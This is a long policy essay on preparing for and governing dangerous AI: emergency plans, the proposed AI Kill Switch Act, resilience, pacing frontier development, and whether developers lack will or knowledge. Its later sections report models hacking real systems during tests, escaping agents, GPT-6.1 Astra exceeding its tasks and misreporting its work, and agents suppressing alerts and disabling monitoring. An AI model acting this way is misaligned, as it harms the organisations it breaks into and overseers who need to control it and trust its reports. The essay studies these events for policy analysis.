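- A developer pauses work on a similar model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and carries on without the safeguards.
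- A company publishes the weights of a model after tests suggest that its safeguards are adequate. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around them, and the model makes biological weapons much easier to develop.

Some response is still possible in the first scenario. Wasil and colleagues propose that the government halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts, all within 48 hours. But they think the best time to act is before the rapid improvement begins.

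For the other two of their three scenarios, Wasil and colleagues rely mainly on rules for developers rather than on emergency response. Nobody can recall model weights once they have spread, so the recommendations are mostly preventive: stronger security at developers and limits on publishing the most dangerous models.

In the third scenario, at least, the government could still fight an outbreak by detecting it early, isolating the sick and distributing medicine, even though it couldn't withdraw the published model. Most of the people doing this work would be doctors and public health officials, who don't need to know anything about AI.

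### National plans

China has gone furthest in adding AI to its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and describe four phases of response: preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. China has used the same four phases for natural disasters and public health emergencies.

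The guidelines' structure is more developed than their preparation for a catastrophe. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese AI regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security failures, and mechanisms to prepare for catastrophic risks are still underdeveloped. But Chinese regulators can act quickly. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments, and the central authorities soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

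The United States has reporting duties for AI, but according to The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, it has no federal plan for responding when a system becomes dangerously capable. If a problem crosses state lines, officials who receive a report at California's Office of Emergency Services may therefore have no agreed next step. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal incident response frameworks. To carry this out, CNAS recommends that AI companies help update the government's cyber response manuals and join officials in regular exercises.

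Australia has decided to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors warn that officials would probably fall back on their plans for cyberattacks. Those plans cover events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon doesn't breach any system, so the cyber plan could put the wrong minister in charge and call in the wrong experts. Many of the companies that officials would need are overseas.

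Grundy and Sadler's example shows that some preparation depends on the cause of the emergency. Generators and medicine are useful whatever the cause, but a plan for who takes charge and whom they call has to fit the incident.

Grundy and Sadler call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. If they are right, Britain has capable responders but no agreed plan for using them. Chatham House, a London think tank, says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre plays a central role in responding to cyberattacks. The think tank also proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a strong candidate because it has technical staff and early access to models.

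### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would fill part of the American gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow or stop their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

According to Broadband Breakfast, a system would be covered only if training it took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A new model could be on sale for months before it earned that much. A company that only published a model's weights might never be covered.

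Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could lead to an order, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. California's SB 53 sets a threshold for property damage that is ten times higher. The lower threshold makes sense for an emergency power, which should apply before an incident becomes the kind of catastrophe SB 53 defines. It is less clear whether the department could act when a model does exactly what a criminal asks.

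The order would have to be proportionate. The department might first tell a company to limit access, reduce the system's computing power or disable one ability, and only later to shut the system down. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no access to its servers. Inspectors could then check that it had complied.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for an emergency like the runaway agent in the hospital example. Officials who relied on these reports might learn of the emergency after it was over. SB 53 requires a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

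The maximum fines are $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day. If most of that came from one model, the company would lose far more by shutting it down than by paying the fine. The fine alone might not be enough to make the company obey, though it would have other reasons to, including lawsuits and public anger.

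The bill might have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, partly because it excludes structured testing. It also covers only systems offered to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. Some exclusion for testing is sensible, because companies would have a reason to test less if every failed test counted as an incident. But the exclusion could end as soon as a system under test affected computers outside the test.

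One draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. This suggests that the bill was not a knee-jerk reaction to that incident, contrary to concerns reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The timing may also explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. A switch also can't shut down stolen copies, and it may fail against a system that has learned to resist shutdown. The bill is most useful in the simpler case where a developer could stop a harmful system but hesitates because of the cost.

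### Resilience and a blackout

Response deals with an incident under way, while resilience determines how much damage the incident does. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting, by repeatedly identifying new risks, choosing and carrying out ways to reduce them, and checking whether those measures worked. They group the measures as avoidance, defence and remedy, and one of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure.

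For an attack on a power grid, avoidance would include agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers. Defence would include using AI to find and repair weaknesses in the grid's software before attackers find them. Remedies would include backup power for hospitals, practice in restarting the grid, and compensation for losses.

In a hypothetical example, an attack cuts power to 40 hospitals for six days, and their generators have fuel for two. Restart drills would shorten the blackout to four days, and larger tanks would make the fuel last three days.

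| | Blackout | Fuel lasts | Total hospital-days without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 6 days | 2 days | 160 |
| Restart drills | 4 days | 2 days | 80 |
| Larger fuel tanks | 6 days | 3 days | 120 |
| Both | 4 days | 3 days | 40 |

Together the two measures cut the time without power by three-quarters. They would do the same after a storm, so the hospitals would benefit even if no AI attack ever happened.

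Resilience can also make containment easier. Suppose shutting down a group of data centres would cost the public $2 billion but prevent $50 billion of harm if an alarm is real. Judged on expected costs alone, officials should act if the alarm has more than a 4% chance of being real. If hospitals and payment systems had backups, the shutdown might cost only $500 million, and the threshold would fall to 1%. Gruetzemacher argues for this kind of investment because leaders who expect a shutdown to be survivable are more likely to order one when they need to.

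He also wants to redesign infrastructure so that some losses of control never become permanent. For example, large power plants could have a physical shutoff that no one can disable through a computer. He thinks such measures are much easier to enact than limits on AI development, but says they would take significant resources and that it's unclear who could manage the work. The measures depend on an exhaustive list of the ways a very capable system could permanently escape human control, and people may miss some.

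Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A hospital can buy a generator within months, but retraining staff or rebuilding a national grid takes much longer.

### Limits on emergency powers

If shutdowns cost less, it also becomes easier to order one for a bad reason. An official with emergency powers might use them against a company that had criticised the government, or keep them long after the danger had passed. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that many American states define a disaster so broadly that a governor could apply laws meant for floods to AI. These laws often let governors suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

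Cato would require objective, verifiable findings before a governor could declare an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless legislators approved it within a short time, such as 14 days. It would also have a fixed end date, and each renewal would need fresh evidence and another vote. The law would list the powers a governor could use. Several states adopted limits like these only after arguments over COVID-19. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless legislators extend them.

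The time limits would have little downside, because a governor could still act in the first hours. The independent finding is harder to arrange, because the developer would have most of the evidence and few states employ anyone who could assess it over a weekend. A state that adopted Cato's rule would need experts on call, with a right to see the company's records. California should work out how to get an independent finding before it creates the emergency shutdown power proposed in Newsom's package.

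Chatham House would let emergency powers start automatically when an incident meets conditions set in advance, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. This proposal is compatible with Cato's approach if the powers also end automatically. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days without a vote, about three times as long as Cato suggests.

### False reassurance and permanent harm

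Preparation may make people feel safer than they are. Thierer fears that companies would meet only the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety. The public might also assume that officials can switch off any AI system, even though the Kill Switch Act would cover only a few large commercial ones. And developers may take more risks if they expect others to limit the damage.

Realistic drills are the best way to counter false confidence. If officials practise the hospital incident and can't reach the cloud company for nine hours, they learn that the plan doesn't work while the failure harms no one. An exercise that everyone is sure to pass is worse than none because it adds to that confidence without testing the plan.

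Drills can't help with irreversible harm. A good response to a pandemic can reduce the number of deaths but can't bring back the first victims. Gruetzemacher's definition of a loss of control includes cases in which regaining control is impossible. He has no response plan for these cases and can only recommend changes beforehand that would make them less likely. A government that spent its whole budget on response would have almost no protection against such risks.

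### Lessons that don't bind developers

Preparedness also does not by itself prevent the next incident. Suppose investigators find that the agent's developer had cut its testing from two weeks to two days to release the update before a rival's. The hospitals install backups, and officials correct their contact lists. If nobody requires longer tests, the developer and its rivals still have the same reason to hurry, and the next update may fail in a way the backups don't cover.

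The Kill Switch Act would make companies keep forensic records so that "we actually learn from failures", as Ted Lieu's office puts it. Zhang and colleagues likewise want developers to revise their safety policies after each investigation. But developers can just as easily weaken a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

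Governments could prepare for this stage too. Chatham House observes that crises usually activate existing plans rather than produce new ones. Negotiators had a draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries were ready to adopt it in 2016. Legislators could similarly pass a law now that lets a regulator make an investigator's findings binding on every frontier developer. Without such a law, the developer in the hospital case could ignore a recommendation from investigators to run longer tests.

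## The case that the pace of development must be limited

People who want to limit the pace of AI development argue that the other policies don't remove the competitive pressure that led the developer in the hospital example to cut its testing. Competition would still determine how fast models become more capable. If researchers need three years to develop a safeguard and competing developers build a dangerous model in one, the safeguard comes too late. Giving officials the power to block models helps, but they would have to use it on one model at a time while the race continued.

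### From an open letter to a permanent ban

The mildest proposal is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed in July 2026. They warned that automated AI research might speed up development until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier development, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rough count that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both companies endorsed the letter.

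Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, found the wording too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers would close a bridge that had either chance of collapsing. But the soft wording probably helped attract signatures, because people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to prepare for a slowdown.

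Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress now. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and feared a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion with more capable agents. Within six to 12 months, he wrote, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models can, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

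Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also outlined a law under which a developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

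Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants much more than the waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without falling behind.

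Barnett and Scher (2025), governance researchers at MIRI, would go further still. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. They expect governments to need it to halt development, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to believe it was safe to continue. They reject light regulation because they think companies would keep racing and dangerous models would spread. They also doubt that better defences would compensate, since biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.

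Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Enforcing that would require a way to tell, before a system is finished, whether people could control it. No current test can do this, so a workable ban would have to use a substitute such as computing power, and it would also ban some harmless systems.

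### Why neither developer slows down alone

Competition can push developers to race even when both would prefer to slow down, as this example with invented figures shows. If two developers move at the same speed, each earns $20 billion. If only one races, it earns $27 billion and the slower one earns $10 billion. Each decision to race also creates a risk of catastrophe that costs each developer $8 billion in expected losses. The table shows one developer's expected earnings after those losses.

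| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer races | $19 billion | $4 billion |

Each developer would slow down if it were sure the other would. But a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so both may end up with $4 billion instead of $20 billion. The public would also suffer losses, which the table omits.

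The temptation to race may be stronger than in the table. If racing alone earned $30 billion, a developer could expect $22 billion from it and would race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. Trust would be enough to end the race in the table, but ending a prisoner's dilemma would also require a penalty for cheating.

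A national fine could provide that penalty if both developers were in the same country. A $3 billion fine for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both versions, whatever the rival did. But the fine would have to punish speed, whereas current American laws punish things like missing plans and late reports.

If the rival is abroad, the fine slows only the domestic company. With the figures in the table, the foreign developer would then slow down too, provided it could verify that the domestic company had done so. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would race and expect $22 billion, leaving the domestic company with $2 billion. Lifland's plan to pause before negotiating therefore makes more sense if China's incentives resemble those in the table, and Amodei's refusal to pause if they resemble the prisoner's dilemma.

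Research grants may even strengthen the temptation to race. Suppose publicly funded research halves the losses from each racing developer to $4 billion. If both race, each now expects $12 billion, up from $4 billion. But a developer that races alone now expects $23 billion, more than the $20 billion from slowing down together, so the research has created a prisoner's dilemma. Preparedness that halved the losses would have the same effect.

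The result also depends on how dangerous developers believe racing is. A developer that expected its own racing to cost it more than $10 billion would slow down whatever its rival did. One that saw no danger would race even if its rival slowed down, so the least worried developer can set the pace for the others.

Events since September fit this account. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). General support for slowing down did not stop Google from releasing models quickly, though that doesn't prove that it neglected safety. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists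 who agreed on limits for early DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

### Who is outside national incentives

A country's fines, grants and lawsuits have little effect on three groups:

- **Foreign developers.** A government can keep a foreign model out of its market, but it can't easily stop a company from training one elsewhere. Export controls on chips are an exception, since they can slow a foreign developer without its consent.
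- **States that use AI themselves.** A government is unlikely to fine its own army or intelligence service, and it can't easily fine another country's.
- **Users of open-weight models.** The developer can neither monitor them nor cut them off.

Rules on a few leading companies can keep a dangerous ability out of general use only until open-weight models catch up. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so his estimate also roughly indicates how long open-weight models take to catch up. They could take longer if those companies keep their best models private.

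A slowdown by the leading American companies would give defenders more time before the most advanced abilities appeared. It would do much less to delay open-weight models that are close behind, unless their developers slowed down too. This is a reason to include those developers in any agreement, but it also makes an agreement hard to reach. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, President Trump promoted American leadership in AI, while President Xi Jinping has been urging other countries to use open-source models, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes.

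### What an agreement would need

The parties would have to agree on what to limit, how to detect and respond to cheating, and when the limit would end. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme in which developers would pause together whenever a model failed tests for dangerous abilities. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so even a domestic agreement would probably need the government's help.

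Lifland would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap is easier to state than a safety standard, because the parties don't have to agree on how dangerous a particular model is.

It may also be easier to check. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so inspectors could look for large data centres and trace chip sales, though they would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Under Amodei's waiting period, a new model could answer customers' questions and do safety research but not help make its successor more capable. All three kinds of work might run on the same machines, and some research serves both safety and capability.

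Even a single company's slowdown is hard to verify. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that no outsider had seen the original schedule. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. American and Chinese officials would have even more reason to keep each other's inspectors out, because an inspector who can check a training run may also learn how to copy it.

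Barnett and Scher admit that an Off Switch would be difficult to build, and their report is largely a list of about 400 unanswered research questions. But many of these questions are about chips, data centres and security, which governments could start studying before agreeing on any limit.

### The lead, the benefits and the regulator

Slowing down could let a less careful developer take the lead, and this risk is greater for a long slowdown than for a short one. The two-month delay Lifland estimates would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of six to 12 months. The later milestone would be delayed by up to five months, most of a six-month lead. A slowdown of many years would last longer than the lead, which is why Lifland thinks it requires an agreement with China.

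A government could also try to lengthen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants export restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, along with stronger protection against model theft. These measures would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they would also give China a reason to see the whole plan as an attempt to hold it back.

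Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay would cost the public $1 trillion in lost benefits. It would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Researchers might achieve that reduction if they used the year well, but the public would lose the same $1 trillion if researchers learned nothing.

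Some critics are more afraid of the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Barnett and Scher accept that governments might abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and propose that several countries enforce it jointly to reduce that danger.

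### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first discussed AI dangers at a high level in 2023. When their officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

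Talks resumed in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In May the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. When they met again on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

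None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and the US government has refused to consider such a limit. In September Trump rejected Amodei's call with the words "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. On the day he met Xi in November, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. Beijing called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

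Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the incident channel may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would require each government first to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree with the other on which ones to pass on.

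## Whether developers lack the will or the knowledge

Supporters of a slower pace expect researchers to use the extra time to make AI safer. That works if the safeguards don't exist yet, but if companies are neglecting safeguards that already exist, a delay mostly postpones the problem, and penalties would be more effective. So the choice between incentives and research depends partly on whether developers lack the will to use safeguards they know about or nobody knows what would work.

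If developers lack the will rather than the knowledge, investigators should keep finding that a standard precaution would have prevented an incident and that the company skipped it to save time or money. Safety should improve within weeks once neglect becomes expensive, without any new invention. Companies with the same knowledge but different leaders or finances should have quite different safety records.

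If developers lack the knowledge to make models safe, failures should continue at companies that spend heavily on preventing them, and should also occur at laboratories that don't sell products. More pressure would delay or cancel products without making them safe. The same problem should appear at every developer whose models reach a certain level of ability, and it may get worse as models improve.

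Developers always know one remedy, which is to not run a model they can't control. In that sense, every failure is a failure of will. Distinguishing a lack of will from a lack of knowledge is only useful if a "known remedy" means one that lets the work continue with tradeoffs a careful company would accept.

### Test networks with a live internet connection

The clearest case of carelessness in 2026 involved Irregular, an Israeli company that builds simulated networks for testing how well AI models can hack. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular attributed all the cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The test machines had a live internet connection, although the models were told they had none.

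Anthropic disclosed its part on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found six runs in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of these organisations hadn't noticed until someone told them.

Preventing the AI hacking breaches required no new science, because an engineer can check whether a machine is online. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports that Effort, an American publication, investigated and blamed basic security shortcomings. Effort also found that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. If this second-hand account is right, clearer instructions would have prevented at least some of the damage.

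The models' behaviour is harder to attribute to carelessness. Mondaq's *Capture The Flag, Capture The Company Data* reports that one model continued its attack after concluding that its target was probably real, while another stopped because it reached the same conclusion. If Anthropic had known how to make all its models stop, the faulty connection would have mattered much less.

Commercial haste can't explain every case either. On 25 July Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, began a cyber test that allowed models internet access. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Even well-resourced testers can therefore misjudge what these models will do. But the institute began the test four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack,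 so it had some warning.

The Hugging Face attack had both causes. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, but OpenAI had missed chances to notice their activity since late May.

By September OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful, and it had tightened its security at considerable expense. On 20 September a research model still gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI knew the remedy and was trying to use it, but made a mistake. Heavier fines might do little to prevent such mistakes, but an outside auditor who checked the settings could catch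 some of them. OpenAI could also make such alerts stop the run automatically.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decline of monitoring

The best evidence that developers lack knowledge is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to launch in October but said on 28 September it had shelved. In internal tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model more deceptive than its predecessor.

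The model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had tested the model, found the fault and given up a launch, but according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it still had to investigate what had caused the decline. This suggests that OpenAI lacked knowledge more than will, since a company that had merely skimped on safety would have some idea of what it had skipped.

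But customers also want the persistence that causes trouble. In July OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. If training a model to finish its work also makes it ignore limits, a developer can choose less persistence and sell a less useful product, but it doesn't know how to make a persistent model that respects limits.

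The problem may also be growing as models improve. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI did release, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if neglect were the only cause, there would be no obvious reason for the problem to grow as models become more capable.

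Developers partly make up for unreliable models by monitoring them. People or other AI systems check a model's actions, and often the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of trouble. Monitorability, researchers' term for how easy this is to do, appears to be declining. OpenAI published research in November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month earlier, the company had reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

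Anthropic may have similar difficulties. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations.

If monitorability keeps falling, developers will lose a safeguard. A company could take the same precautions every year and still see less each year of what its models were doing. Researchers might find a replacement. Developers might also be able to keep a model's reasoning readable by accepting weaker performance, but they would then have to decide how much performance they were willing to give up for safety.

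Some gaps in testing have more familiar remedies. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that tests based on a single prompt may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). The company recommends longer test conversations and expert reviews. Developers could start doing both now, though they would cost more than automated single-prompt tests.

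The failures of 2026 suggest that keeping models off the internet depends mostly on how careful developers are, while making models respect limits depends mostly on knowing how to do it. Penalties and audits should therefore help more with containment, and research more with the models' behaviour.

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's defence

The same disagreement has reached the courts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in an environment with known weaknesses. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

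This reply is weaker than it sounds. A problem might affect every lab because nobody can solve it, or because they are all racing and skipping the same precautions. Irregular's tests affected three developers, and the cause was avoidable. OpenAI would have a better defence if it could show that it took precautions experts had expected to work.

Bonta's account also has a gap, because a company can foresee that a model might escape without knowing how to contain it. The strongest evidence for his view would be internal warnings that managers ignored, or security proposals they rejected as too slow or expensive. No court has tested his allegations yet.

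### Pauses that no law required

How companies behave when no law compels them is more direct evidence of their will. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for handling dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

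Anthropic didn't need research to know how to pause. The new condition depends on its rivals' progress, so competition is the most likely reason for the change. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues more generally that companies resist fixed triggers for action because these limit managers' freedom under competitive pressure. Vague commitments also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

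Yet from July to September the same companies held back some of their work. Much of that work involved reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good results. The table draws on Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and the companies' own statements, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's account of Meta's delay.

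| Developer | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and other tool-using work with its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved 28 September |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier RL training | Several weeks, reported 31 August |
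| Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Delay disclosed in September |

The speed of OpenAI's repairs suggests that it lacked the will more than the knowledge. Within weeks the company isolated its research systems better, expanded its monitoring and restarted training. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays". It apparently knew how to do much of this work but hadn't thought it worth the effort and delay before the attack.

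The September pause is more ambiguous. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found flaws that nobody had known about, but companies have long paid people to attack their systems to find weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

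Fear of liability is one of several motives companies could have for pausing. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June, claiming that the company hid ChatGPT's risks. But California opened its formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack only in September, after OpenAI's first pause. The investigation can't have caused that pause, although OpenAI's lawyers could have expected an investigation. Bonta was also examining Anthropic by September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

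If reputation were the main motive, companies would act when the public found out about a problem. AI developers have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. These delays are consistent with concern for reputation, but also with companies taking weeks to work out what had happened.

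OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by bad publicity, because the public didn't know about the model's faults. But an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release it. Jain said that the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases. It may therefore tolerate more risk from models it uses internally, though an agent could break into another company without ever being released.

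Expected regulation probably matters as well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI invited four outside groups to assess its models in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord. A company that expects binding rules can prepare early, and may hope that voluntary measures will persuade legislators to write milder rules.

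There is also good evidence of concern, especially among staff. Many had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and some people who spoke to Axios thought new training should stop. Some employees feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A company's willingness to act therefore depends on who in the company makes the decision.

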